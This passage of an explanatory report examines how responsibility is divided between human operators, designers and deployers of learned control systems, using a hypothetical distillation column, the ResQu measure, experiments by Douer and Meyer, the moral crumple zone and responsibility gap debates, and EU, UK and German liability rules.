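and therefore scores 0.29. The table gives the scores of other operators. Its second row assumes that one recommendation in 1,000 is dangerous, and that the policy errs equally often in each direction.

| What the operator does | Departures from the policy | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts every recommendation | 0% | 0 |
| Corrects every dangerous error and nothing else | 0.1% | 0.01 |
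| Departs at random, rarely | 1% | 0.08 |
| Departs at random, more often | 5% | 0.29 |
| Ignores the policy and tosses a coin | 50% | 1 |
| Always does the opposite | 100% | 0 |

The operator who disagrees at random in 5 per cent of cases scores about 25 times as much as the one who prevents every accident. The measure's main weakness is that its formula has no term for whether an action was right or what it led to, so it counts arbitrary disagreement as responsibility but not correct agreement. An operator who checks an independent gauge every time, and agrees because the policy is right, scores the same as one who is asleep. The operator in the last row, who reverses every decision, also scores 0, because anyone who knows the recommendation can predict what that operator will do.

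Rare faults make the problem worse. In the column's risk assessment, the policy caused dangerous pressure once a decade and the operator stopped nine such events in ten, which cut the frequency of ruptures by 90 per cent. But the operator overrode the policy only once in about 5.8 million minutes. With the same two equally likely recommendations, the operator would score about 0.000004. A deployer should therefore investigate a score near zero, because the operator may have no information of their own, or may have good information and seldom need to act on it.

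### What the model predicts

Douer and Meyer applied the measure to a simplified weapon system to show how the share depends on people's and machines' abilities. The system classifies each object it detects as a target or a harmless object, and a person decides whether to engage it. The person also observes the object independently, for instance by eye while the system uses radar. In the model, the person and the system each have a value of $d'$, the signal-detection measure of how well they tell targets from harmless objects.

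A rational operator adjusts their own decision threshold based on the system's output. When a reliable system reports a target, the operator needs only weak evidence to agree and very strong evidence to disagree. The more reliable the system, the further the threshold moves, until the operator's own observation hardly ever changes the decision.

When the system's $d'$ is more than twice the person's, the person's share of the responsibility is below 20 per cent. At more than three times it is close to zero, and at less than a third the person has nearly all of the responsibility. If the two $d'$ values are equal, the person's share is 40 to 60 per cent when both are high and 60 to 80 per cent when both are low, because a poor system's output adds little to what the person already sees. Douer and Meyer conclude that people have a significant share only when they contribute something the automation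 lacks, such as an independent source of information. On the column, a separate pressure gauge would increase the operator's share more than a second approval button would.

These results assume that the system's designer and the person weigh mistakes in the same way. If the designer fears missed targets far more than the person does, the system will report many doubtful objects as targets and the person will trust its reports less. For a system three times as good as the person, the person's share rises from under 10 per cent to between 40 and 50 per cent when the two thresholds differ more than tenfold. A very cautious alarm on the column would also raise the operator's share, because the operator would have to sort real alarms from false ones.

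The model can also assign the same share to someone who approves each action and someone who watches and can stop it, because both see the same information and have the final word. But this holds only if the person always decides in time, since the model has no variable for what happens when the operator does nothing.

### What the model assumes

The calculation requires the system's probabilities to stay the same long enough to estimate them from records. Retraining the policy changes those probabilities, and so does an operator who learns or gets tired. Douer and Meyer suggest recalculating the share at intervals and checking how much it changes when the inputs do.

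The model also doesn't account for time pressure. It could assign the column's operator a large share because $d'$ is high, even when the cooling-water pump stops and nobody could respond in time.

For the weapon example, the model assumes that the person is rational and knows exactly how good the system is. It also assumes that the person's errors are unrelated to the system's. If the policy and the operator's screen both depend on the same stuck sensor, that assumption is false and the calculated share is too high.

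The entropy formula needs a list of separate actions, but a valve or a steering wheel moves continuously. A deployer would have to group valve positions into bands, and the choice of bands would affect the score. For moving machines, *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) proposes a different approach, based on how far the range of feasible actions shrinks. Finally, the ResQu share is an average over many decisions and can't be calculated for one past event. Douer and Meyer (2023) developed separate measures for past events in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*.

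### Students with a warning light

Real people may not behave like the rational person the model assumes. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested this with 60 students who played quality inspectors. Each student saw a rectangle and judged whether it came from a batch of short, intact items or long, defective ones. The two batches overlapped, so height alone wasn't enough to tell which batch an item came from. A red or green light showed an automated system's classification.

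Half the students had batches that were hard to tell apart ($d' = 1$) and half had easier ones ($d' = 2.3$). Every student worked with two lights, one right 69 per cent of the time ($d' = 1$) and the other 87 per cent ($d' = 2.3$). They practised with each light for 50 rounds before another 50 that counted towards a prize. Douer and Meyer then calculated each student's actual share from their choices. In a second experiment, 30 more students, all with the harder batches, used two accurate lights. One was set to the same weighting of mistakes as the students'. The other was set so cautiously that it flagged nearly every defect but also 65 per cent of the intact items.

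| Student | Light | Predicted share | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 69% | 77% |
| Weak | Accurate | 12% | 46% |
| Strong | Weak | 87% | 85% |
| Strong | Accurate | 47% | 60% |
| Weak (second experiment) | Accurate | 12% | 43% |
| Weak (second experiment) | Accurate but very cautious | 73% | 85% |

The predicted and measured shares correlated at 0.98 across the six conditions, so the model is good at predicting which arrangements give people a larger share. Its estimate of the share's size can be far off, though. Weak students with an accurate light had more than three times the predicted share, and the second experiment reproduced this result.

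Douer and Meyer attribute the difference to the weak students' overconfidence in their own ability, which led them to overrule the accurate light too often. Together with the light, these students achieved a $d'$ of 2.0, compared with 2.3 for the light alone. Obeying the light every time would have improved their decisions and reduced their measured share of responsibility to zero.

A later experiment makes it possible to estimate how often they were wrong to interfere. For *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2022) put 60 students into pairs, with one student doing the hard version of the task and the other watching. With the accurate light, the measured share was 49 per cent, compared with the same prediction of 12 per cent. The published response rates imply that the players overruled this light in about 15 per cent of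 rounds, whereas an ideal player would have done so in under 2 per cent. The light had been right in about seven out of ten of the rounds in which the players overruled it.

A deployer can make the same check. Reporting the operator's share with the proportion of departures that proved correct would distinguish useful disagreement from interference, which the share alone can't do.

The pairs also rated how much the player had contributed, on a scale from 1 to 7. The players' average rating of themselves fell from 4.5 with the weak light to 2.5 with the accurate one. The observers' average rating of the players fell only from 4.2 to 3.1. The observers noticed that the accurate light was better, but didn't account for it enough when judging the player.

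Almost all participants in these experiments were undergraduates, mostly in engineering, at one Israeli university. They saw a defect in 40 per cent of rounds and learned at once whether they had been right. A column operator may wait months for a real fault, so the experiments are weak evidence of how large that operator's share would be.

### A false alert in a dairy

In *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019) applied the model to an Israeli cheese factory. The factory's automation was a simple alert system with no learned policy. When a sensor reports that one of the 30 milk containers is empty, the control-room operator presses a button that flushes it with detergent. About once a month, a sensor short-circuits and reports a container as empty when it still holds milk. If the operator trusts the alert and flushes the container,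 the milk is ruined. To check first, the operator must leave the control room for 15 minutes, climb a ladder and look inside.

Only about one alert in 3,900 is false. The operators estimated that, relying on memory, they would be right 90 per cent of the time about whether a container was empty. Even when an operator thinks the container is full, the alert has a 99.8 per cent chance of being right. Flushing a full container loses 5,040 shekels in ruined milk and detergent, but at those odds the average loss from flushing is only about 11 shekels. Going to look costs nearly 750 shekels in lost production. The cheapest rule is therefore always to obey the alert, and an operator who follows it has a share of zero.

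The researchers described three incidents to five people at the factory and asked how responsible the operator was for the loss. In the first, the shift supervisor had filled a container half an hour earlier and left the control room. The operator obeyed a false alert and ruined 2,000 litres of milk worth 10,000 shekels. A control-room operator rated the operator's responsibility as low, but the shift supervisor, the quality manager, the finance chief and a production worker put it at or near 100 per cent. When the loss was smaller and the alert more plausible, the supervisor and the two managers assigned only part of the responsibility to the operator.

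In the third incident, the operator suspected a false alert and went to check, but the container was empty. Most of the five thought checking had been right. Even so, the supervisor, the finance chief and the production worker held the operator responsible for the delay. These three had also held the operator responsible for not checking in the first incident.

Douer and Meyer later cited this study as evidence that managers held operators more responsible than was justified. They compared this judgement to the fundamental attribution error, people's tendency to explain someone's behaviour by their character and overlook their situation. The evidence is thin, since only five people took part and Douer and colleagues call the answers anecdotal.

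The managers may also have been partly right about the first incident. The score of zero depends on treating every alert as an average one. A container's milk lasts about four hours, so an alert half an hour after filling is much more likely to be false than most. With 10,000 shekels at stake, going to look is cheaper once the chance of a false alert exceeds about 7 per cent. The supervisor and managers also said that the operator could have called the supervisor, which would have cost little and which the model left out. But the operator may not have known when the supervisor filled the container. Showing the time of the last filling beside each alert would have given any operator a good reason to doubt this one.

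### Choosing from fewer actions

Software can also limit an operator's influence by removing options from the screen. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects people's sense of responsibility in *Don't blame me*. They analysed results from 274 people, recruited online, who supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten short flights. Thirty seconds into each flight, a sound signalled a problem such as bad weather. Ten seconds later the video stopped, and the participant had up to seven seconds to choose from actions such as landing or flying higher.

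The screen always showed six actions. One group could choose any of them. For the other groups, a simulated AI greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. Participants could also reject all the available actions. In the first nine flights, the AI always left the correct action available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that every participant experienced at least one crash. Afterwards, participants rated their own moral responsibility on a seven-point scale, along with that of the AI and its developer.

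Faas and colleagues found that people with a single option felt less responsible than those with two, four or six options, and felt that they knew less and had less influence on the crash. Felt responsibility did not differ significantly among the other three groups. Only the single-option group differed in performance, deciding more accurately and faster than the others. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ significantly between groups.

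The participants' sense of responsibility dropped only when they had one option left, whereas the ResQu model would predict a steady decline. If each of the six actions is the right one equally often, and people choose evenly among those left to them, the model's score would be 1 with six options, 0.77 with four, 0.39 with two and 0 with one.

That drop has other possible explanations. The single-option group could hardly make a mistake in the first nine flights, while the others could crash the drone through their own choices. Some of the responsibility the others reported may have been for those earlier crashes. Nobody could control the final crash, whether they had one option or six. If people with more options felt more responsible for it, the extra options had made them feel in control when they weren't.

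The lack of a difference between two, four and six options is also tentative, because Faas and colleagues chose a sample large enough to detect a medium-sized effect but could have missed a smaller one. They were surprised that shorter menus did not improve accuracy. One likely reason is that the AI removed the most unsuitable actions first, which few people would have chosen anyway. The participants were not trained operators, and no real drone was at risk.

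### Screens that steer the operator

Faas and colleagues conclude that designers may remove ineffective options as long as the operator keeps a meaningful choice. They warn against pseudo-choices, such as offering one suitable action and one obviously unsuitable one. Their own experiment included something close to this, since participants could always reject every action, but doing so could not save the drone. They did it in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions. On the column, a screen that offered only "accept" and "shut down the whole plant" would have the same fault. The operator would appear to have a choice, and might feel responsible, but would almost always accept.

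The experiment can't show whether a single option is safer in practice, because its AI was never wrong in a way that a person could correct. In nine flights the AI's choice was right, and in the tenth no action would have worked. An operator's freedom to choose is most valuable when the software recommends the wrong action and a better one exists, which the experiment didn't test. A designer who wants to test a shorter menu should include faults in which the software greys out the correct action, and count how often operators notice and find a way round it.

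Limiting the operator's choices can work well when the software makes mistakes. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) had 1,600 people play a game about containing wildfires. A trained AI agent narrowed the set of actions at each step, and the player chose from what remained. A second program learned how much freedom to leave the players. People with this help did about 30 per cent better than people playing alone, and over 2 per cent better than the AI agent playing alone. The players' choices therefore contributed to the result, though most of the improvement over unaided play came from the AI. The stakes are also higher in a plant than in a game, because one wrongly removed action could cause an accident.

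For the column, these results favour a short menu that the operator can leave. During a pressure alarm, the screen could highlight two or three responses and require one deliberate step to reach the others. The override button should stay outside the menu, so that a fault in the software that chooses the options can't disable it.

If the designer nevertheless reduces the menu to one button, the deployer can't count the operator as an independent protection layer, because the operator can only carry out what the software has decided. Waiting for the operator to press the button also uses up time the column may not have. If the software is reliable enough to choose the action for the operator, it would usually be safer to let the software act at once and give the operator a way to stop it.

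## Assigning duties and liability before the system runs

An operator who can only press the one button the software offers has little influence over the hypothetical distillation column, but the deployer may still have written "responsible for safe operation" into that operator's job description. Before start-up, someone has to decide what each person's duties are and who will be liable if the column burns a contractor. Philosophers and lawmakers have proposed different answers, and one influential argument is that sometimes nobody can be held responsible for what a learning machine does.

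### The responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) explains how the operating manual divides responsibility for an ordinary machine. The manual describes how the machine will behave, which gives control to whoever puts it into use. That party is responsible for the results while the machine behaves as described, and the manufacturer is responsible when it doesn't. (Matthias calls the first party the operator, but on the column it is mostly the deployer.) Sometimes nobody has control, as when a technician on Earth steers a Mars vehicle into a hole because of a sandstorm and a 20-minute radio delay. Society then blames no one and shares the cost.

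Learning upsets this division because the machine's behaviour changes after delivery. In one of Matthias's examples, the lifts in an office tower use reinforcement learning to keep adapting to the traffic, and one day they leave an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, which costs the company a lot of money. The manufacturer can reply that the lifts had changed their own settings and that nobody could have predicted the delay. A proof that the lifts will eventually reach the best average waiting time does not rule out such delays, because learning by trial and error requires errors. Matthias also rejects statistical assurances, since knowing that 97 per cent of lifts run close to their best guarantees nothing about the other 3 per cent.

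Matthias argues that supervision can't always restore control, because some machines have information that people lack and others handle too many variables too fast for people to follow. Society can't give these machines up either, because simpler programs can't do their work. More and more harm will therefore come from actions that nobody controlled well enough to deserve blame.

The argument is weaker for the column than for the lifts. If the deployer freezes the policy's weights, the version that runs in March is the one the designer tested in January. Nobody can interpret the weights or predict every valve movement, but an engineer can see that nothing in the reward formula discourages high pressure. The deployer could also run the column with the fallback controller, perhaps using more steam, so whoever chooses the policy to save steam can answer for that choice.

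Matthias concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without advertising their dangers. This concession applies broadly. The column's risk assessment predicted dangerous pressure about once a decade, so the deployer can't call it unforeseeable merely because nobody knew when it would happen. Statistics can't guarantee the outcome of a single event, but a company can still be responsible for the failure rate it accepted.

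Perhaps nobody deserves blame if the policy keeps learning in operation, the designer has tested the learning method thoroughly, the deployer has installed every reasonable safeguard, and the column fails in a way no competent engineer would have expected. Even then, the contractor can receive compensation, because the law often makes companies pay without proof of fault. Matthias mostly treats moral responsibility and liability together, which makes the responsibility gap look wider than it is.

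### Denying the gap, or filling it with the machine

Later philosophers distinguish several responsibility gaps that Matthias treated as one. There may be nobody to blame, nobody who can explain the harm to the people it affected, nobody who must account for it in public, or nobody who felt a duty to prevent it. In the column example, one gap can occur without another. A plant manager may be able to give the contractor a full explanation even if no one did anything wrong. If every engineer assumed that someone else was watching the pressure, nobody felt a duty to prevent the accident, and that gap existed months before it happened.

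Some philosophers deny that there is a responsibility gap. In one version of this view, a machine has no right of its own to act freely, so it acts only under a right lent by its user. The user becomes responsible by lending that right, before the machine has done anything. For the column, the user would be the manager who authorised direct control. The view works well for duties and compensation but less well for blame, because a manager who gave permission after a careful assessment has agreed to answer for the result even if they did nothing wrong.

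Another approach treats people and machines as collaborators, with the person as supervisor. This describes the engineer who sets the reward and limits for the column's control policy better than it describes the operator, because someone who can only switch the policy off does not direct its work.

Matthias attributes the faulty behaviour to the machine but doesn't suggest blaming it. The usual objection to holding the policy itself responsible is that a machine can't suffer, so punishing it achieves nothing, and praise and blame don't correct it either. Retraining would change the column's policy, but so would a software update, and nobody regards that as punishment. Elish (2019) adds in *Moral Crumple Zones* that non-human entities can't answer to society in ways that serve justice.

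In 2017, the European Parliament suggested considering a status of "electronic person" for the most sophisticated robots, which could then owe compensation themselves. Legal personhood does not require feelings, since companies have it. But unlike a company, a learned policy has no assets, so its designer or deployer would have to fund the compensation. If they put in too little, an injured contractor would be worse off than without the new status. Compulsory insurance would provide the money without creating a new legal person.

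### The person nearest the accident

Elish describes almost the reverse of Matthias's problem. When control is spread over many people and machines, blame falls on the person nearest the accident rather than disappearing. Elish calls that person the moral crumple zone. Unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver, it protects the technology's reputation by making the operator take the blame.

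One of Elish's cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. On 28 March 1979, workers clearing a blocked pipe accidentally cut off a flow of cooling water. The reactor shut down automatically and a relief valve opened, but the valve jammed open and let cooling water drain away. The backup supply was blocked because someone had left valves closed after a test two days earlier, and no indicator in the control room showed this. The operators also had no direct reading of the cooling water level. They inferred it from another tank, which stayed full, and concluded that there was too much water. They switched off the remaining pumps, and over a third of the core melted.

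Newspapers blamed human error. The presidential commission described systemic problems, but also wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures". Elish accepts that the operators' actions made the accident worse, but objects to ending the explanation there, because managers had ignored repeated clogging for weeks and had told workers to test the valves in a way that cut corners.

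The rules for approving a machine can determine in advance who will be blamed when something goes wrong. In Elish's account of the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilots a specified time to take control. If the pilots then fail, they are the only part of the system that can have malfunctioned under that definition. A designer could do the same with the column by specifying that the policy works correctly whenever an alarm sounds at 2 bar. After the cooling-water pump stops, that alarm leaves the operator 6 minutes for a response that takes 18. The relief valve would open, and every component except the operator would have met its specification.

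Some operators avoid becoming crumple zones. In the 1980s, a software error caused the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, to give patients massive overdoses while its screen showed that it had delivered no dose. Reports blamed the computer. Elish points out that the technicians' only sign of the overdoses was patients' pain, and that the accidents became public only after months of inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Operators are more likely to become crumple zones just after a well-publicised accident, and when they knew something was wrong but lacked the information or authority to fix it. These few well-known cases can't show how often operators are unfairly blamed, but they suggest that the column's operator is most at risk in the first week after an accident, when the public knows only that somebody was on duty.

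The EDPS warns organisations against using human oversight as a "fall back responsibility" when a system fails, including in industrial control rooms. If a controller misses a critical alert, investigators should ask why the system let alerts pile up and why the procedures gave too little guidance. They should also examine the alert thresholds and how well communication worked under stress. They can do this only if the deployer has kept the evidence, so the column's log should include what was on the operator's screen, how many other alarms were sounding, and which controls each person used.

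### Meaningful human control

Blaming someone more senior would be no fairer if that person didn't understand the learned policy. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) try to define a relationship between people and machines that makes it fair to hold people responsible. They write mainly about weapons but apply the same account to self-driving cars. The account has two necessary conditions, and neither requires a person to approve each action.

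The tracking condition requires a system's behaviour to change with the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and with the facts that bear on those reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of software that distinguished wolves from huskies almost perfectly in photographs, but did so by detecting snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Good results in ordinary conditions therefore don't show that a system meets the tracking condition.

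The column's policy fails this test by itself. Avoiding a rupture is a strong reason to cut the steam, but pressure affects the policy's actions only when it affects level, temperature or steam use. The whole installation does better because a shield or an automatic trip responds to pressure. Changing the surroundings can also help. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for automated vehicles that can't deal safely with cyclists, and rerouting the column's discharge pipe follows the same reasoning.

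The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will deal with them, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. Neither group meets the condition, so there is a responsibility gap even though everyone meant well.

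This could easily happen on the column. The designer's engineer knows that the reward omits pressure, but assumes that the plant controls it separately. The plant manager accepts responsibility for the column, but assumes that software that can balance level against steam must also control pressure. A single meeting could prevent this misunderstanding if the engineer explained the omission and the manager accepted the remaining risk in writing.

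Under this account, operators have their own duty to check, before relying on a system, that it will let them do what they ought to do. Designers should make this check possible. The column's operator might test the override and compare the two pressure readings at the start of each shift. An operator can't inspect the policy's training in the same way, and has to trust the people who did.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that how responsive a system has to be depends on the setting, but they don't specify a level. They also accept that a system under meaningful human control can serve bad ends. A deployer that knowingly ran the column close to its limit to save money might meet both conditions. The account identifies who should answer for that decision, but somebody still has to set a safety target.

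### A formal account of the human in the loop

Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, use the theory of computation to distinguish human-in-the-loop arrangements. They treat the machine as a program that can pause and query an outside source, called an oracle, which in this case is a person. A query counts as real only if its answer can change the result, and the power to halt the machine with no result doesn't meet that condition.

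Let $x$ be the input, $g$ and $h$ the machine's calculations and $f$ the person's answers. In trivial monitoring, the machine asks no real questions, so the result is $g(x)$ unless the person halts it. In endpoint action, it asks exactly one, at the end, and the answer is the result:

$$f(g(x))$$

In involved interaction, the answers go back into the calculation:

$$a_1 = f(g_1(x)), \quad a_2 = f(g_2(x, a_1)), \quad \dots, \quad \text{result} = h(x, a_1, \dots, a_n)$$

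With a route planner, a driver who can accept or reject one route is monitoring trivially, one who picks from several routes takes an endpoint action, and one who settles the destination, stops and type of road step by step is involved. Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematics does not account for human limits. Answering twenty yes-or-no questions gives the same information as choosing one of $2^{20}$ (about a million) routes, but only the questions are practical for a person.

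The column doesn't fit neatly into these categories. Its override gives the operator a real choice, because it hands the valves to another controller rather than just halting the policy. The arrangement is closest to endpoint action over a single minute, but over a shift it becomes an involved interaction, even if the operator never touches the button. This is because the operator has 480 chances to override, and each affects what comes next. Chiodo and colleagues classify a self-driving test car as trivial monitoring, even though its driver could brake and steer. The label alone is therefore not enough to determine how much the operator should answer for.

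Chiodo and colleagues claim that these arrangements force a choice between explaining a decision and attributing responsibility for it. In an involved interaction, each real question reveals something about what the machine is doing, which breaks one large black box into several smaller ones. But the interaction also produces a long chain of human and machine steps, which makes it hard to tell which step caused the harm. When the person only gives a single approval at the end, it is easy to see what they did but hard to see why the machine made its proposal.

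This is an argument, not a theorem, because the formalism doesn't define explainability or responsibility. Attribution is difficult partly because it can take so many simulator runs. If the column's log contains 20 yes-or-no answers, an engineer with a frozen policy and a good simulator can change one answer at a time and rerun the episode, which takes 20 runs. Testing every combination would take about a million. Even then, a changed answer might have led to new questions, and no simulator can predict for certain how the operator would have answered them. Better records therefore reduce the trade-off but don't remove it.

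The clarity of endpoint action can also mislead, because it shows who approved the action but not whether that person could have known better. This is how moral crumple zones form. Chiodo and colleagues, who share this concern, sort failures into five groups: the machine, the workflow, the interface, the person, and outside pressures such as unreasonable laws. The list began with ethics consultations at start-ups, and only one group covers the operator's own shortcomings. They want lawmakers to favour involved interaction and courts to avoid making the operator a scapegoat, perhaps by dividing liability proportionally, as British judges once did among employers who had exposed workers to asbestos.

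Involved interaction makes sense for a slow start-up of the column, where the operator can add information at each stage, but it is poorly suited to the stopped pump because the operator has no time for questions.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* (2024) requires deployers to use a high-risk system according to its instructions. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. Deployers must also monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and tell workers before using it at their workplace.

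The words "authority" and "support" are useful to an operator. For example, a deployer that required the column's operator to get a manager's signature before every override would have trouble showing that the operator had authority. But the article doesn't define how much training or support is enough, and it applies only to high-risk systems, which the column's policy may not be. National Law Review reports that the article, like Articles 9 and 14, won't apply before December 2027.

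A weaker duty already covers every AI system. Since 27 July 2026, Article 4 has required providers and deployers to take measures to support their staff's "AI literacy", taking account of the staff's experience and where they will use the system. Under the amendment that introduced this requirement, no one has to guarantee any particular level of literacy. A short course might satisfy the rule and still leave the operator unable to recognise a dirty condenser.

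If a deployer's retraining substantially modifies a high-risk system, the deployer takes over the provider's obligations for it. Under the 2026 amendment, the original provider must then give the new one, among other things, the technical documentation, a description of known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The original provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A deployer planning to retrain the column's policy should therefore secure these commitments in the purchase contract.

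### Who pays under product liability

The AI Act regulates companies but doesn't compensate the contractor. The EU's new Product Liability Directive provides for compensation, but only for products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. As of 5 December it doesn't yet apply, and older products stay under the 1985 rules. The contractor would have to prove the injury, a defect and the link between them, but not that anyone was careless. The directive treats software as a product and the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer.

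Several of the directive's rules suit learned policies. A court deciding whether a product is defective considers the effect of the product's ability to keep learning. It can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control takes on a manufacturer's liability. This can include a deployer, according to the compliance site Agent Liability EU. The directive and the AI Act can both apply to the same incident.

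The directive allows a defence that corresponds to Matthias's gap. A manufacturer can generally escape liability by showing that scientific and technical knowledge at the time would not have allowed anyone to discover the defect, though member states may restrict this defence. It should not help the column's designer, because anyone who reads the reward formula can see that it omits pressure. The directive covers the contractor's burns but not damage to equipment that the plant uses only for business.

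### Two laws for driverless vehicles

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 limits the liability of the person who might otherwise be blamed for a self-driving car's failures. While an authorised car is driving itself, the person in the driving seat is a "user-in-charge" and is immune from prosecution for how it drives. The immunity ends if the car signals them to take over and they fail to do so in the time allowed. They also keep duties unrelated to steering, such as having insurance.

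A company must take responsibility for each authorised car and keep it up to the required safety standard, which must be at least that of careful and competent human drivers. Where nobody on board is in charge, a licensed company must oversee the journey. Hiding or falsifying safety information is a crime. An injured person claims from the insurer under a 2018 law, and the insurer can then recover the money from whoever caused the accident. The Act became law in May 2024, but the government is bringing it into force in stages and has aimed to have the full scheme working in the second half of 2027. For now, the immunity is therefore mainly a model for other laws.

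Germany has had rules for driverless vehicles since July 2021. Each vehicle needs a technical supervisor, a person who can switch it off from outside and clear manoeuvres that it proposes, for instance when roadworks block its lane. The supervisor doesn't have to watch continuously. The vehicle must recognise when it needs help, offer possible manoeuvres with the data to judge them, and stop safely if it can't continue. It must also refuse a manoeuvre that would endanger people, even if the supervisor has cleared it, which means that a shield for these vehicles must check the operator's actions too.

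The German law requires the manufacturer to assess risks and the vehicle's keeper, usually the company that runs it, to maintain the vehicle and provide for supervision. The keeper must pay for injuries up to a limit, even without proof of fault, and its compulsory insurance must also cover the supervisor. Supervisors may still be liable for their own negligence.

Neither law covers a chemical plant, but a deployer can borrow from both. It can follow the British law in holding the operator responsible for a response only when the alarm was clear and there was enough time to act. The operator has ample time to deal with the dirty condenser and can fairly be held responsible for wasting it, but nobody could respond to the stopped pump in time, so the operator shouldn't be held responsible for that result at all. The deployer can follow the German law by replacing "monitors the policy" with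 a short list of definite tasks. A company rule like this can protect the operator from dismissal, but it can't bind a prosecutor or stop the contractor from suing.

### An allocation for the column

Suppose the deployer buys the column's policy from a separate designer. The table assigns each duty to the person with the power and information to carry it out. Each duty goes to an individual because a duty shared by a whole department is easy for everyone in it to neglect.

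| Duty | Who holds it | Power needed | Information needed | Evidence that the holder met it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training limits | Designer's lead engineer | Change the reward, extend the tests, refuse release | The plant's dangerous states, sensor faults and operating range | Signed list of what training covered and left out; test results close to 5 bar |
| Alarm thresholds | Deployer's process engineer | Change alarm settings, order an independent sensor or an automatic trip | Measured human and plant response times; false-alarm rate | A time calculation for every fault left to the operator; a record of each change |
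| Staffing | Plant manager | Hire, set rosters, run on the fallback controller when short of people | Workload, expected number of interventions, results of operator tests | Rosters, training records and tests with planted faults |
| Response | Operator on shift | Override without asking permission | Independent pressure reading, clear alarm, time left | Log of the alarm, the screen, the override and the valve's movement |
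| Retraining | Deployer's safety manager | Reject a new version, restore the old one | What changed, known failure modes, results of repeated tests | Updated risk assessment and signed approval, dated before the new version ran |

The entries depend on one another. The process engineer can't calculate how long operators need until the plant manager has had the operators tested, and the designer can't test for a stuck sensor unless someone has mentioned that possibility. The contract should therefore require the deployer to describe the plant's dangerous states and the designer to describe the policy's gaps. Both should sign these descriptions. This would also satisfy the tracing condition if the signers understand what they have read.

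The operator's row lists an independent reading and enough time as requirements, and the plant had provided neither on the night the level sensor stuck. The process engineer is mainly responsible for the failure, having left both the policy and the screen dependent on one sensor. If the engineer had asked for a second sensor and the plant manager had refused to pay for it, responsibility would shift to the manager, because the engineer lacked the power to carry out the duty. A written refusal is therefore worth keeping.

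Operators also need a way to hand a duty back. If the plant manager adds a second column to the shift and the operator can't watch both, the operator should be free to put one on its fallback controller and record why. The manager then has to find more staff or accept the higher steam bill. Without this option, the operator would be responsible for watching both columns when only the manager could make that possible.

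The contractor shouldn't have to work out which duty in the table was neglected before receiving any money. The deployer's insurer could pay first, as British car insurers do, and then recover the money from the designer if the fault lay in the training. The designer and deployer can divide the cost by contract, but that contract can't reduce the contractor's rights under the new directive. The deployer should also promise not to recover the money from the operator, except for deliberate harm or serious negligence. If everyone in the table did their job and the column still burned someone, the insurer would pay and the company would have no reason to look for someone to blame.

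## Working out who was responsible after an accident

An insurer can compensate a contractor burned in an accident before anyone knows who neglected a duty. The designer and deployer still have to settle which of them ultimately pays, and the next shift needs to know what to change. An investigator therefore has to work out who or what had control at each moment, what each party knew, and what would have happened if one of them had acted differently.

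If the hypothetical distillation column's log records the source of every command, it shows who had control. It is weaker evidence of what the operator knew, because a record of the screen shows what they could have seen, not what they noticed. No log can show what would have happened if the operator or the policy had acted differently. To work that out, the investigator needs a model of the column and a test for deciding which actions mattered.

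### The but-for test and degrees of responsibility

Courts commonly start with the but-for test, under which an action is a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. Suppose the column's condenser is dirty again, so the relief valve will open 30 minutes after the alarm, and the plant needs 5 minutes to respond to the override. The operator presses the override after 27 minutes and the valve opens. Pressing it after 20 minutes would have kept the valve closed, so the delay is a but-for cause. But a policy trained to avoid high pressure would also have kept it closed, and so would an automatic trip. The designer's reward formula and the deployer's decision not to install a trip are therefore but-for causes too, and the test doesn't rank the three.

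The but-for test can also fail to identify anyone. Suppose a shutdown needs two operators to confirm it and neither does. If only one had confirmed, the column would have kept running, so neither operator's inaction is a but-for cause on its own.

The computer scientists Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, deal with this by giving each party a degree of responsibility:

$$\text{degree of responsibility} = \frac{1}{N+1}$$

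A party's score is $1/(N+1)$, where $N$ is the smallest number of other changes needed before the party's action would decide the outcome. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so each voter scores 1/6. After a 6–5 win, each of the winner's voters scores 1. A party scores 0 if no set of other changes would make its action decide the outcome.

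| Rule for shutting down | What the two operators did | Score of each operator who did not confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Both must confirm | Neither confirmed | 1/2 |
| Both must confirm | One confirmed | 1 |
| Either can shut down alone | Neither confirmed | 1 |

The scores need not add up to 1, because they are not shares. They also depend on how the workplace is designed. A manager who requires two confirmations for a shutdown instead of one makes a shutdown harder and halves each operator's score when nobody acts. An investigator who finds that everybody scores low should ask who designed the workplace that way.

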